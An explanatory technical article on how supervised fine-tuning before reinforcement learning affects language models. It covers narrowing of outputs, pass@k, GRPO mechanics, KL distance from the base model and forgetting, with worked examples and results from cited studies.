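# How supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can make a language model rigid

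## Two ways to train a pretrained model, and why their order matters

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Researchers call this pretrained model a base model. To make it follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or operate software, developers train it further, mostly in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers written by people or a stronger model. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model produce its own answers and makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. Developers usually run SFT first and RL second, a practice that spread after the success of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

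SFT before RL can make the RL less effective. A model that has imitated experts for too long may copy them with near certainty, which makes its behavior hard to change with rewards. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025) made an early version of this claim in *SFT or RL?*, about models that read both images and text. They found that when the models had already had instruction training, an SFT stage before RL lowered their results by 12.7% on average. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) blame a loss of plasticity, which is a model's capacity to improve under further training. SFT before RL can still help, but Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) call its benefit "conditional rather than universal" in their literature review, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*.

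### What each method optimises

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. The model is therefore a policy, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is a probability distribution over answers $y$ to an input $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. An expert trajectory is a full worked solution, or a full sequence of actions such as searches and tool calls, that a human or a stronger model produced.

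SFT takes a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs paired with expert trajectories and minimises the negative log-likelihood of the expert's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right]$$

Suppose the model gives three successive expert tokens the probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, so the least expected token accounts for about three quarters of the total. The loss is largest where the expert's text differs most from what the model would have written. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relates supervised fine-tuning to behaviour cloning, an older technique for learning from demonstrations. A well-known weakness of behaviour cloning is that the learner practises only on situations the expert reached. One early mistake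 can lead it into a situation the examples don't cover, and its errors compound from there.

RL maximises the expected reward of the model's own answers, usually with a penalty for straying from a reference policy:

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

For a mathematics problem, the reward $r$ is typically 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. KL is a distance-like measure, defined below, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. As *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes, the reference is usually the SFT model with which RL starts. The order of training matters here because the penalty then discourages RL from moving far from the SFT model, even if a better policy is closer to the base model.

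In the RL formula, $y$ is sampled from $\pi_\theta$, the model being trained. Such data is called on-policy. Expert trajectories are off-policy because they come from another source, and a model's own older answers also become off-policy as training changes the model. *DeepSeekMath* tested how much this matters by fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers, sampled from the starting checkpoint in one run and from the current checkpoint in another. The two runs performed similarly early on, when the checkpoints were still similar, but the run using fresh samples did clearly better later.

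Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, point to a second difference between the objectives. RL lowers the probability of the model's own wrong samples, whereas SFT has only examples to copy. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless show that one can rewrite SFT as an unusual kind of RL. The reward for the expert's exact text is one divided by the probability the model gives that text, and the reward for any other answer, even an equally correct one, is zero. If the model gives the expert's text a probability of one in a thousand, the reward for that text is 1,000.

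Take a problem that a base model solves by algebra in 30% of its samples, solves by trial substitution in 20%, and gets wrong in the other 50%. SFT on an expert's algebraic solution, carried on long enough, pushes algebra toward 100%, and substitution disappears along with the mistakes. RL has no reason to separate the two correct methods. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, give the policy that maximises the RL objective above:

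$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)$$

The exponential multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so algebra and substitution keep their three-to-two ratio. In the ideal case, a small $\beta$ leaves algebra near 60% and substitution near 40%. Real runs learn from small samples and narrow the policy further than the formula implies.

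### One step of GRPO

Most experiments on SFT-then-RL use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Older methods train a second network to estimate how good an answer should be on average, while GRPO samples several answers to the same question and uses their average score as the baseline.

In each step, the model samples a group of answers to a single question. If it samples eight and a checker marks two correct, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages.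 The KL penalty limits this change, as does a clip that removes the incentive to change a token's probability too far in one update.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how much a group can teach. With right-or-wrong rewards and $k$ correct answers out of $G$, the update before the brakes is exactly

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\left(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-\right)$$

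Here $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average directions in parameter space that would make the correct and the incorrect answers more likely. The fraction in front is the group's standard deviation. It peaks at 0.5 when half the answers are right, and it is zero when all eight are right or all eight are wrong. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is all right or all wrong with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For eight answers, that is under 1% at $p = 0.5$ but 66% at $p = 0.05$. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups with zero standard deviation at 44%.

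So GRPO needs the answers in a group to receive different rewards. If the model almost never succeeds, most groups contain only failures. The rewards also match when the model has settled on one answer, because all eight attempts repeat it.

### Entropy, pass@k and KL divergence

Entropy, $H = -\sum p \log p$, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. An even split between two next tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split has 0.06. Liu and colleagues averaged entropy over the tokens of a small mathematics model's answers. The average fell from 0.184 after two passes through the SFT data to 0.024 after 32.

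Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Suppose one model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest, while another has an independent 50% chance of solving any problem on each try. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but the second model's pass@4 is 0.94. The first model's pass@4 is still 0.5 because its extra samples only repeat the first result, so RL on those problems would produce only groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong.

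KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another: $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum P \log (P/Q)$. In the algebra example, the policy that RL reaches is 0.69 from the base model, and the all-algebra policy is 1.20 from it. If the expert had used a method that the base model samples once in a hundred attempts, a policy that copied it completely would be 4.6 from the base model.

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the two training methods minimise it in opposite directions. According to Chen, Razin and colleagues, SFT minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, where the target $\pi^*$ is the source of the example answers. This penalises a model for giving low probability to anything the target produces. RL minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which penalises a model for producing what the target would not.

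### Why developers imitate first

The simplest reason to fine-tune first is to teach the model the answer format. If a checker looks for the final answer inside a box, a correct answer outside the box gets no reward, and a few examples teach the model to use the box faster than trial and error. These examples can help even when their content is poor. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), worked solutions with an error throughout still prepared a model for GRPO, because the layout of the reasoning remained intact. A small set of one-line arithmetic examples prepared the model better than full SFT on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

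Missing knowledge is harder for RL to overcome. RL reweights answers that the model already samples occasionally, so it can't reinforce a needed fact or method that never appears in them. Demonstrations can supply that knowledge, but *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that what SFT can teach depends on what the example data covers.

SFT before RL also makes rewards more frequent. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) studies programming languages with little training data. Without SFT, most of the sampled programs contained syntax errors and scored close to zero, so scores within each group barely differed and the policy stagnated. After SFT, the programs compiled and some passed more tests than others, which gave GRPO the differences in score it needs. By Bay and Yearick's formula, raising the success rate from 1% to 20% cuts the share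 of groups of eight that give no learning signal from 92% to 17%. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports the same problem in another setting, where RL without SFT hardly converged because the untuned model followed the task too poorly to earn rewards.

These arguments weaken as the starting model improves. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026), a study of video question answering, found that current models need little help with format or general knowledge. The existing model Qwen2.5-VL scored 66.1, 71.2 and 56.4 on three benchmarks when trained directly with RL. With an SFT stage first, it scored 61.7, 64.3 and 53.5, all below its scores before any of this training. The paper describes large collections of reasoning examples as often noisy, so bad data may explain part of the drop.

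The amount of SFT also matters, but its effect is hard to isolate. In *SPEAR* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model did best when 30% of the training problems went to SFT and the rest to RL, and larger SFT shares lowered the final result. But each increase also left fewer problems for RL, so the decline may not be due to the extra SFT alone.

### The claim in three parts

"SFT makes a model rigid" runs together several statements that can be true or false separately.

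One claim is that SFT narrows what a model produces. This can be tested with entropy and pass@k, which sometimes disagree. In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the entropy of its final answers fell from 2.45 to 0.85. Yet its pass@100, the share of problems it solves at least once in 100 attempts, rose from 62.0% to 66.0%. GRPO, an RL method, narrowed the answers less, to an entropy of 1.35, and reached a pass@100 of 73.9%. Some narrowing is expected, since learning should remove wrong answers, but it is damaging when it removes correct alternatives. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) measures narrowing more directly in agents, meaning models that act through tools, by counting the distinct sequences of search queries in 64 attempts at the same problem. Variety collapsed after SFT but persisted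 after RL.

SFT is also said to move the model far from its base, which is a different claim from saying that it narrows the model's outputs. A model that always gives the same answer has zero entropy, but its KL divergence from the base is 0.69 if the base gave that answer half the time and 6.9 if the base gave it once in a thousand samples. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect SFT to move the model farther than RL does. Under its assumptions, SFT ends up reinforcing only the strategies in the demonstrations, while RL amplifies every strategy that works on the training tasks and so keeps more of the base model's preferences. SFT would then cause a smaller move when the teacher resembles the model being trained.

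The remaining claim is that both of these hurt RL, which either ends at a lower score or spends its training undoing what SFT did. This claim matters most in practice and is the easiest to test badly. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, by Ding, Chen and colleagues, defines plasticity as the largest improvement that RL can add to an SFT model. By that measure, a model that climbs from 70 to 80 has less plasticity than one that climbs from 40 to 75, yet it is the better model. A smaller gain from RL may mean only that SFT had already produced the improvement. In *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025), longer SFT left RL less to add, but the checkpoints that were stronger before RL were still stronger after it. *From SFT to RL* (2026), on finding security flaws in code, does give evidence of harm, because the final score itself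 fell. GRPO without any SFT did much worse than the rest, but GRPO after five passes of SFT ended 9.1% below GRPO after three.

Researchers use "rigid" loosely. Chen, Tu and colleagues apply it to a reasoning style copied from another model, full of hesitations and moments of insight. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* uses it for thinking patterns that cripple exploration when the imitation loss dominates joint SFT and RL training. Liu and colleagues use it for over-confident predictions and the parameters that cause them. Here, a model is rigid only if it has lost alternative behaviours and also responds weakly to reward. Plasticity is the opposite. Low entropy does not make a model rigid if RL still improves it, and neither does a small gain from RL if the model had little left to learn.

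## How imitation narrows what a model produces

The arithmetic of a single training step shows why SFT on an expert's solution drives out correct alternatives along with the mistakes.

### What one training step does to the alternatives

Before a language model picks a token, it computes a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, for every candidate $i$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

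$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the expert's token is $y$, the SFT loss at that position is $\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, also known as cross-entropy. Training moves each logit against the slope of the loss, so the push on each one is

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y, \qquad -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = -p_i \;\;\text{for every } i \neq y$$

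Imitation raises the logit of the expert's token by one minus its probability and lowers every other token's logit by that token's own probability. The decrease doesn't depend on correctness, so two equally likely alternatives fall by the same amount even if only one of them would have led to the right answer.

Suppose a model solves a quadratic equation by factoring 50% of the time, by completing the square 30% of the time and by the quadratic formula 20% of the time. All three methods work, and the first word of the solution determines which one the model uses. The expert solution it is trained to imitate uses factoring. With a step size of one, the first update changes the three logits by +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, and the probabilities become 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14. After about 33 updates, they are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and entropy has dropped from 1.03 to 0.11 nats (the unit for entropy computed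 with natural logarithms).

The change does no harm on this equation, because factoring works, but it does harm on an equation that has no neat factors. If the model chooses among the three routes in the same proportions there, the chance that at least one of eight attempts uses a route other than factoring falls from 99.6% before the change to 15% after it.

RL updates the same logits differently. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, write out the update for REINFORCE, a simple RL algorithm. It has the same form as the SFT update, but it applies to a route the model itself sampled, and the reward multiplies it. Averaged over samples, the push on each route is its probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. Now suppose the model misremembers the quadratic formula, so that the third route always fails:

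| Route | Probability | SFT push | Average RL push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring (correct, in the data) | 0.5 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| Completing the square (correct, not in the data) | 0.3 | −0.30 | +0.06 |
| Misremembered formula (wrong) | 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.16 |

SFT lowers the probability of the correct alternative more than that of the mistake, because the model used the alternative more often. RL raises the probability of both correct routes, but it can still narrow a model. Dang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with several equally good options, REINFORCE and GRPO without a KL penalty eventually settle on one of them. If an option becomes more likely early on by luck, it is sampled more often, which raises its probability further.

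A real solution has hundreds of tokens, and the model has little choice about most of them. *HE-SNR* (2026) found that next-token entropies cluster around the values for one, two and three equally plausible candidates. According to *LP-SFT* (2026), the uncertain positions are often branching points in the reasoning, where a small change can alter the final result. *HE-SNR* also found that uncertainty fell sharply after SFT, with more probability on the top candidate. This is useful where only one token is right, such as the result of a sum, but at a branching point it removes an alternative line of reasoning.

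### Repeated passes and single solutions

The gradient that raises the probability of the expert's token shrinks as that probability approaches one, but it never reaches zero. When the training data has one solution per problem, the loss is lowest when the model gives that solution a probability of one. *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026) likewise notes that the policy that minimises this loss is deterministic on the training examples.

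One pass through the data, or epoch, rarely gets that far. It also offers some protection if the dataset is varied, with some equations solved by factoring and others by formula, because a model that hasn't memorised which method goes with which equation has to keep both. Further epochs let it memorise the pairing. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment in which entropy nearly halved between one epoch and six. Variety across the dataset doesn't fully prevent this narrowing. Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, cite evidence that models solve fewer problems in repeated attempts when each training problem comes with only one kind of solution, even if the dataset as a whole balances the kinds.

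Training ends up somewhere different when the data contain several solutions to the same problem. If route $i$ appears with frequency $q_i$ and the model gives it probability $p_i$, the average push on its logit is $q_i - p_i$, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the data. If the three routes appear equally often, the loss is lowest when the model gives each a probability of one third, which is an entropy of 1.10 nats, and more epochs do not change that minimum.

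Training on several solutions per problem works only if the solutions really differ. In *Reasoning Path Divergence* (Ju, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a language model compared the solutions to 1,600 mathematics problems, each with at least ten solutions, and judged that for 58% of the problems they all followed essentially one strategy. Training on three dissimilar solutions for each of 100 problems, instead of one for each of 300, raised pass@16 by 2.8% on average and left pass@1 about the same. Fithian and colleagues got a larger effect by having a model write five solutions in a row, each meant to differ from the last. This raised pass@100 by 10.8 to 12.5 points on three programming tests, while using five independently sampled solutions changed it by between −3.4 and +1.8 points.

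Some experiments found no benefit from fewer passes over the data or more solutions per problem. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for a fixed number of updates, training for many epochs on a small set of long reasoning examples worked better than training for fewer epochs on a larger set. The paper does not establish why. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), training on ten problems with five solutions each worked about as well as training on fifty problems with one each. Neither result rules out narrowing, because a model can score higher while losing alternative ways to solve a problem.

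### Pass@k while SFT continues

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) give the starkest example of this narrowing in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a base model from Meta, on 12,000 problems from MATH and tested it on the other 500. The model had to state the answer with no reasoning first.

| SFT epochs | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4K |
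|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

The model's accuracy on a single attempt kept improving, but when given 256 attempts at each problem, it solved about a third fewer problems by the fourth epoch than after the first. A 70-billion-parameter model had an equally large drop in the share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256), from 68.8% to 44.2%.

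The two trends look contradictory, because on any single problem they can't diverge. If the model solves a problem with probability $\rho$, its pass@k is $1-(1-\rho)^k$, which rises whenever $\rho$ does. The averages can move apart only if $\rho$ rises on some problems and falls on others. Dang and colleagues express this as an upper limit:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pass@}k] \;\le\; 1 - \Big( \big(\mathbb{E}[1-\rho]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\rho) \Big)^{k/2}$$

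A lower average error raises the limit, and a wider spread of success rates between problems lowers it. In the paper's experiments, SFT lowered the average error but also widened the spread. Success rates moved toward zero or one, so the model nearly always solved a problem or nearly always failed it.

Chen, Raventós and colleagues trace the split to overconfidence. They found that the probability the model gave to its most likely answer rose with every epoch, yet by the end only a small portion of the highly confident answers were correct. The easiest training problems made this worse. Late in the first epoch, another batch of them already lowered expected performance at pass@256. They also tried a loss that stops raising the model's confidence once it is fairly high. This recovered much of the lost coverage, which supports their explanation.

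These figures overstate the loss of mathematical skill, though. A model that answers without reasoning is partly guessing, and over thousands of attempts, varied guesses are more likely to include the right answer. The same 8B model's pass@4K on AIME24, a set of problems from a 2024 American competition, fell from 80.5% to 35.8%. But every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 4,000 random guesses would include the right one about 98% of the time. Much of the drop may therefore come from the model making fewer lucky guesses.

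When the researchers trained the 8B model on written-out reasoning instead, the effect was far milder. Pass@64 rose from 51.2% to 61.7% between the first and third epochs, then levelled off. It was 60.9% by the fifth, a difference within the margin of error. Pass@1 rose from 4.3% to 9.9% over the five epochs. This result is more relevant to SFT before RL, where the examples usually contain reasoning.

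Training on worked reasoning doesn't always prevent a fall in pass@k at larger values of k. Dang and colleagues trained two small models for ten epochs on worked solutions to school and competition problems. Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. They also sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem from one of the models and counted the distinct final answers and the distinct sequences of arithmetic operations. Both counts shrank as SFT went on, and the model came to put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (OpenAI, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, had reported a similar pattern. The share of problems solved in 100 guesses peaked within the first few epochs and then dropped, although single-guess accuracy kept rising.

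Broader data softened the effect. Dang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model for five epochs on OpenThoughts-114k, a collection of mathematics, science and programming questions with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. On AIME24, the model's pass@1 climbed steadily, while its pass@16 and pass@32 grew more slowly after a while but never fell.

Sampling at a higher temperature, a setting that flattens the model's probabilities, can counteract the narrowing, but it also makes errors more likely. At a temperature of 2, routes with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 change to 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08, so the model takes the rarer routes more often. However, the setting applies to every token. Where the right token has a probability of 0.98 and a hundred wrong ones share the rest equally, the same temperature lowers the right token's probability to 0.41. Dang and colleagues found that high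 temperatures improved pass@k but made individual answers less accurate.

### Evidence that SFT adds correct routes

The strongest counterevidence comes from Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*. They compared base models of three sizes with versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. This form of SFT is called distillation because a stronger model writes the examples. Each model answered each problem 256 times. The researchers grouped answers whose text overlapped heavily and counted the groups, separately for correct and incorrect answers. The table gives the average number of distinct correct groups per problem. AMC23 is an easier American competition.

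| Model size | AIME24, base | AIME24, after SFT | AMC23, base | AMC23, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 4.4 | 22.2 | 15.1 | 26.4 |
| 7B | 7.3 | 39.1 | 19.9 | 23.8 |
| 14B | 7.5 | 38.5 | 32.8 | 24.1 |

SFT increased the number of correct routes on the hard problems about fivefold. On HumanEval, a programming test, the 7B model's result rose from 23.6 to 48.9. RL applied directly to the same 7B base model cut its correct routes on AIME24 from 7.3 to 3.3.

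Part of the increase in correct routes follows from higher accuracy alone. A model that answers correctly ten times in 256 can show at most ten correct routes, so a more accurate model has more chances to show variety. The AMC23 results fit this explanation. The gain was small at 7B, and SFT reduced the number of correct routes at 14B, where the base model already had many. But accuracy can't explain the whole increase, because RL also raised accuracy and yet reduced the number of correct routes.

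The measure also counts differences in wording, even when the method is the same. The size of the increase depends heavily on how similar two answers must be to share a group. For the 7B model on AIME24, the measure rose only from 3.3 to 5.6 with a looser threshold, but from 8.2 to 85.2 with a different measure of text overlap. It rose each time, but the fivefold figure shouldn't be treated as exact.

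DeepSeek's data contained several answers to each problem, which should help to preserve variety if the gradient argument is right. To check this, Matsutani and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5B base model themselves for five epochs on s1k-1.1, a small dataset with one reasoning trace per problem. Correct routes still increased, but on AIME24 only from 4.4 to 6.9, while incorrect routes more than doubled, from 88.2 to 188.9. So training on one solution per problem doesn't always narrow a model, though most of the routes it added here were incorrect.

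Pass@k doesn't count differences in wording, and distilled models also do well on it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the 7B model distilled from R1 scored clearly higher than its base model at every number of attempts, while RL remained limited to what the base model could already solve. This makes it hard to argue that SFT always shrinks the set of problems a model can solve.

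*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports a less favourable result. It followed two lines of models through their training. The line built to reason at length had lost most of its variety in meaning before RL began. The line built to follow instructions still had some left, which RL then reduced, and both ended at similar levels. The reasoning models still made logically distinct claims, so whether they count as narrow depends on whether one measures the similarity of their answers or the logic within them.

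### When SFT narrows a model and when it widens it

Whether SFT narrows a model's output depends mostly on whether the examples contain something the base model almost never produces. Suppose a model uses two familiar routes with probabilities 0.6 and 0.399, and a third only once in a thousand attempts. If the examples show all three equally often, SFT can bring each to one third, which makes the output more varied and raises its entropy from 0.68 to 1.10 nats.

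If the examples show only the third route, SFT can raise that route's probability to 0.98 and leave the others at 0.01 each. Entropy falls to 0.11, yet the model can now solve problems it almost never solved before. In eight attempts, its chance of trying the new route at least once rises from under 1% to near certainty, while its chance of trying at least one of the old routes drops from near certainty to 15%. Pass@k rises or falls depending on how many test problems need the new route and how many need the old ones.

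Researchers disagree about what a model gains from a stronger teacher. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that it gains new reasoning patterns. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) tested this by training a model on a teacher's answers, using only questions that the base model already answered correctly in some of its samples. It compared this model with DeepSeek's distilled model, which had learned from some 800,000 of R1's responses, and concluded that new knowledge, rather than new reasoning patterns, extended what the model could solve. If that is right, training on a teacher's solutions to problems that the base model can already sometimes solve will mostly make it solve them more consistently.

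SFT can also increase variety within a single answer. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a small number of examples from a stronger model made the student more likely to try several approaches before settling on one. Such a model may solve more problems on its first attempt but still lack the variety across attempts that GRPO depends on, if every sample tries the same approaches in the same order.

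SFT is therefore most likely to narrow the range of a model's outputs when it runs for many epochs on problems the base model can already solve, with only one solution shown for each. It is most likely to widen that range when a stronger teacher supplies facts or methods the base model lacks, and when the examples show several ways to solve the same problem.

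## How far imitation moves a model from its starting point

SFT can move a model far from its base, whether it narrows the model's output or widens it. This matters because training on one task can damage unrelated skills, and because RL starts from the model that SFT produces. Researchers call this move "distribution shift", but they also use the phrase for two other things.

### Three meanings of "distribution shift"

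Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a stronger model's algebra solutions. The fine-tuned model now writes different text from the original when both get the same problem, and KL divergence measures this shift from the base model. The partial answers also shift, because the model continued only the stronger model's partial solutions during training but has to continue its own in use. If the developer then tests the model on geometry, the tasks shift as well.

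One of these can occur without the others. For example, a test on new algebra problems involves no shift in tasks, but the model still has to continue its own partial solutions.

*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) found that RL had only a small advantage over SFT when the tasks changed, though researchers often credit RL with coping better with such changes. When the training and test problems came from the same dataset, SFT gave the best result in 15 of 18 settings. When they came from different datasets, GRPO, an RL method, was best in 29 of 54 settings and SFT in 19, but GRPO's average lead over SFT was less than one percentage point. All of these datasets involve calling tools, so the change of task was fairly mild. Larger changes can produce bigger effects, including a fall in accuracy during SFT that later RL partly reverses.

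### How errors compound in the model's own text

The KL divergence between two models' whole answers is a sum over token positions. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, give the formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The partial answers $y_{<t}$ come from $P$, the distribution named first. In SFT, $P$ is the expert and $Q$ is the model, so the loss covers only partial answers that the expert wrote. It does not directly limit what the model does after a mistake the expert would never make.

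Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance per token of making such a mistake. An answer of 1,000 tokens would contain one bad token on average if the model always recovered at once, but 368 tokens at or after the first mistake if it never recovered. In short answers, the average without recovery grows roughly with the square of the length, from 4.9 tokens in an answer of 100 to 18.8 in an answer of 200. Real models fall between these cases, and examples in which the expert corrects a mistake should help them recover.

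RL avoids this mismatch because the model practises on its own partial answers, including its mistakes. Shenfeld and colleagues cite Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell, who showed in 2011 that a learner can do better by practising on-policy than by copying recorded examples, even when the same expert supervises both.

Changing a few tokens can be enough to make a solution fail. Meng and colleagues had an RL-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B work on AIME24 problems. Where its predictions differed enough from the base model's, they used the base model's next token instead. Replacing about 29 tokens per answer, or 5% of the text, cut accuracy from 25.5% to below 8.3%, roughly the base model's level. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable. The RL model had trained on its own partial answers and still failed to recover, so on-policy training doesn't guarantee that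 a model can continue unfamiliar text correctly.

### Distance and forgetting in "RL's Razor"

*RL's Razor* is the main study of whether distance from the starting model matters. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model that already followed instructions, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. Some runs used SFT, and others used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. The SFT examples came from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics, with one correct solution per problem, and from OpenAI's GPT-4o for chemistry. The researchers then tested each model on six unrelated benchmarks, covering areas such as general knowledge, instruction following and programming, and counted any drop in score as forgetting.

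A training method can seem to cause more forgetting just because the model has learned more of the new task. To account for this, the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between new-task performance and scores on old benchmarks. With RL, the old scores barely changed as performance on the new task improved. With SFT, they fell substantially, most of all when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, didn't improve SFT's trade-off on the chemistry task. RL also caused less forgetting in a robot-control model trained to pick up a can, judging by how well it could still open and close drawers.

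Shenfeld and colleagues studied what determines forgetting in a much smaller experiment that they could repeat hundreds of times. They trained a simple network to recognise clothing and to label each image of a digit with any digit of the same parity, so a 2 could be labelled 0, 4 or 8. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while another used 0 and 4 for even digits and 1 and 5 for odd ones. RL rewarded any label of the correct parity.

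The amount of forgetting followed a single curve as a function of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, the divergence between the starting policy $\pi_0$ and the trained policy $\pi$ on the new task. The curve explained 96% of the variation across SFT and RL runs. In the language models, a similar curve explained 71%. Measures of how much the network's weights had changed explained only 34% to 58% in the small experiment. Measuring KL divergence on the new task also requires no data from the old tasks.

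The strongest evidence came from changing the SFT labels. The researchers calculated which fully correct labels were closest to the network's existing predictions and used them for SFT. The network then forgot less than it did with RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* similarly reports that SFT on simulated RL samples reduced forgetting in models that learned to solve jigsaw puzzles. These experiments suggest that SFT usually causes so much forgetting because of the examples developers choose, and that imitation itself need not cause it.

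Other work gives less support for KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between KL and forgetting on one dataset, but on another, models that moved farther often lost less of their ability to follow instructions. The evidence against the rule is weak, because there were only six runs for each combination of model and task, but it suggests the rule may not hold everywhere.

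### Why RL tends to stay close

RL may move the model less than SFT because it trains on the model's own samples, because it lowers the probability of wrong ones, or both. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these effects on the chemistry task by comparing GRPO and SFT with two other methods. One was a form of RL that trains only on the model's correct samples, and the other was an off-policy method that also trains on wrong answers. The first behaved much like GRPO and the second much like SFT, so it was on-policy data that kept the model close to its starting point.

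Their theoretical argument starts with the policies that never give a wrong answer. The one closest to the starting policy is the one that drops all the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their old proportions. If the starting model is correct with probability $p$, this policy is at a distance of

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = -\log p$$

That gives 0.69 in the earlier algebra example, far less than the move needed to copy a rare solution. But if the starting model is right only 1% of the time, RL can't reach a perfect policy and stay close, because even the nearest one is 4.6 away.

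Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the perfect policy nearest the model's starting point, among those the model can represent, even without a KL penalty. Each update keeps the correct samples and fits the model to them. The proof assumes that the policies form a mathematically simple family and that each update fits those samples almost exactly. Neural networks don't generally form such a family, so the theorem describes a tendency of real RL rather than a guarantee.

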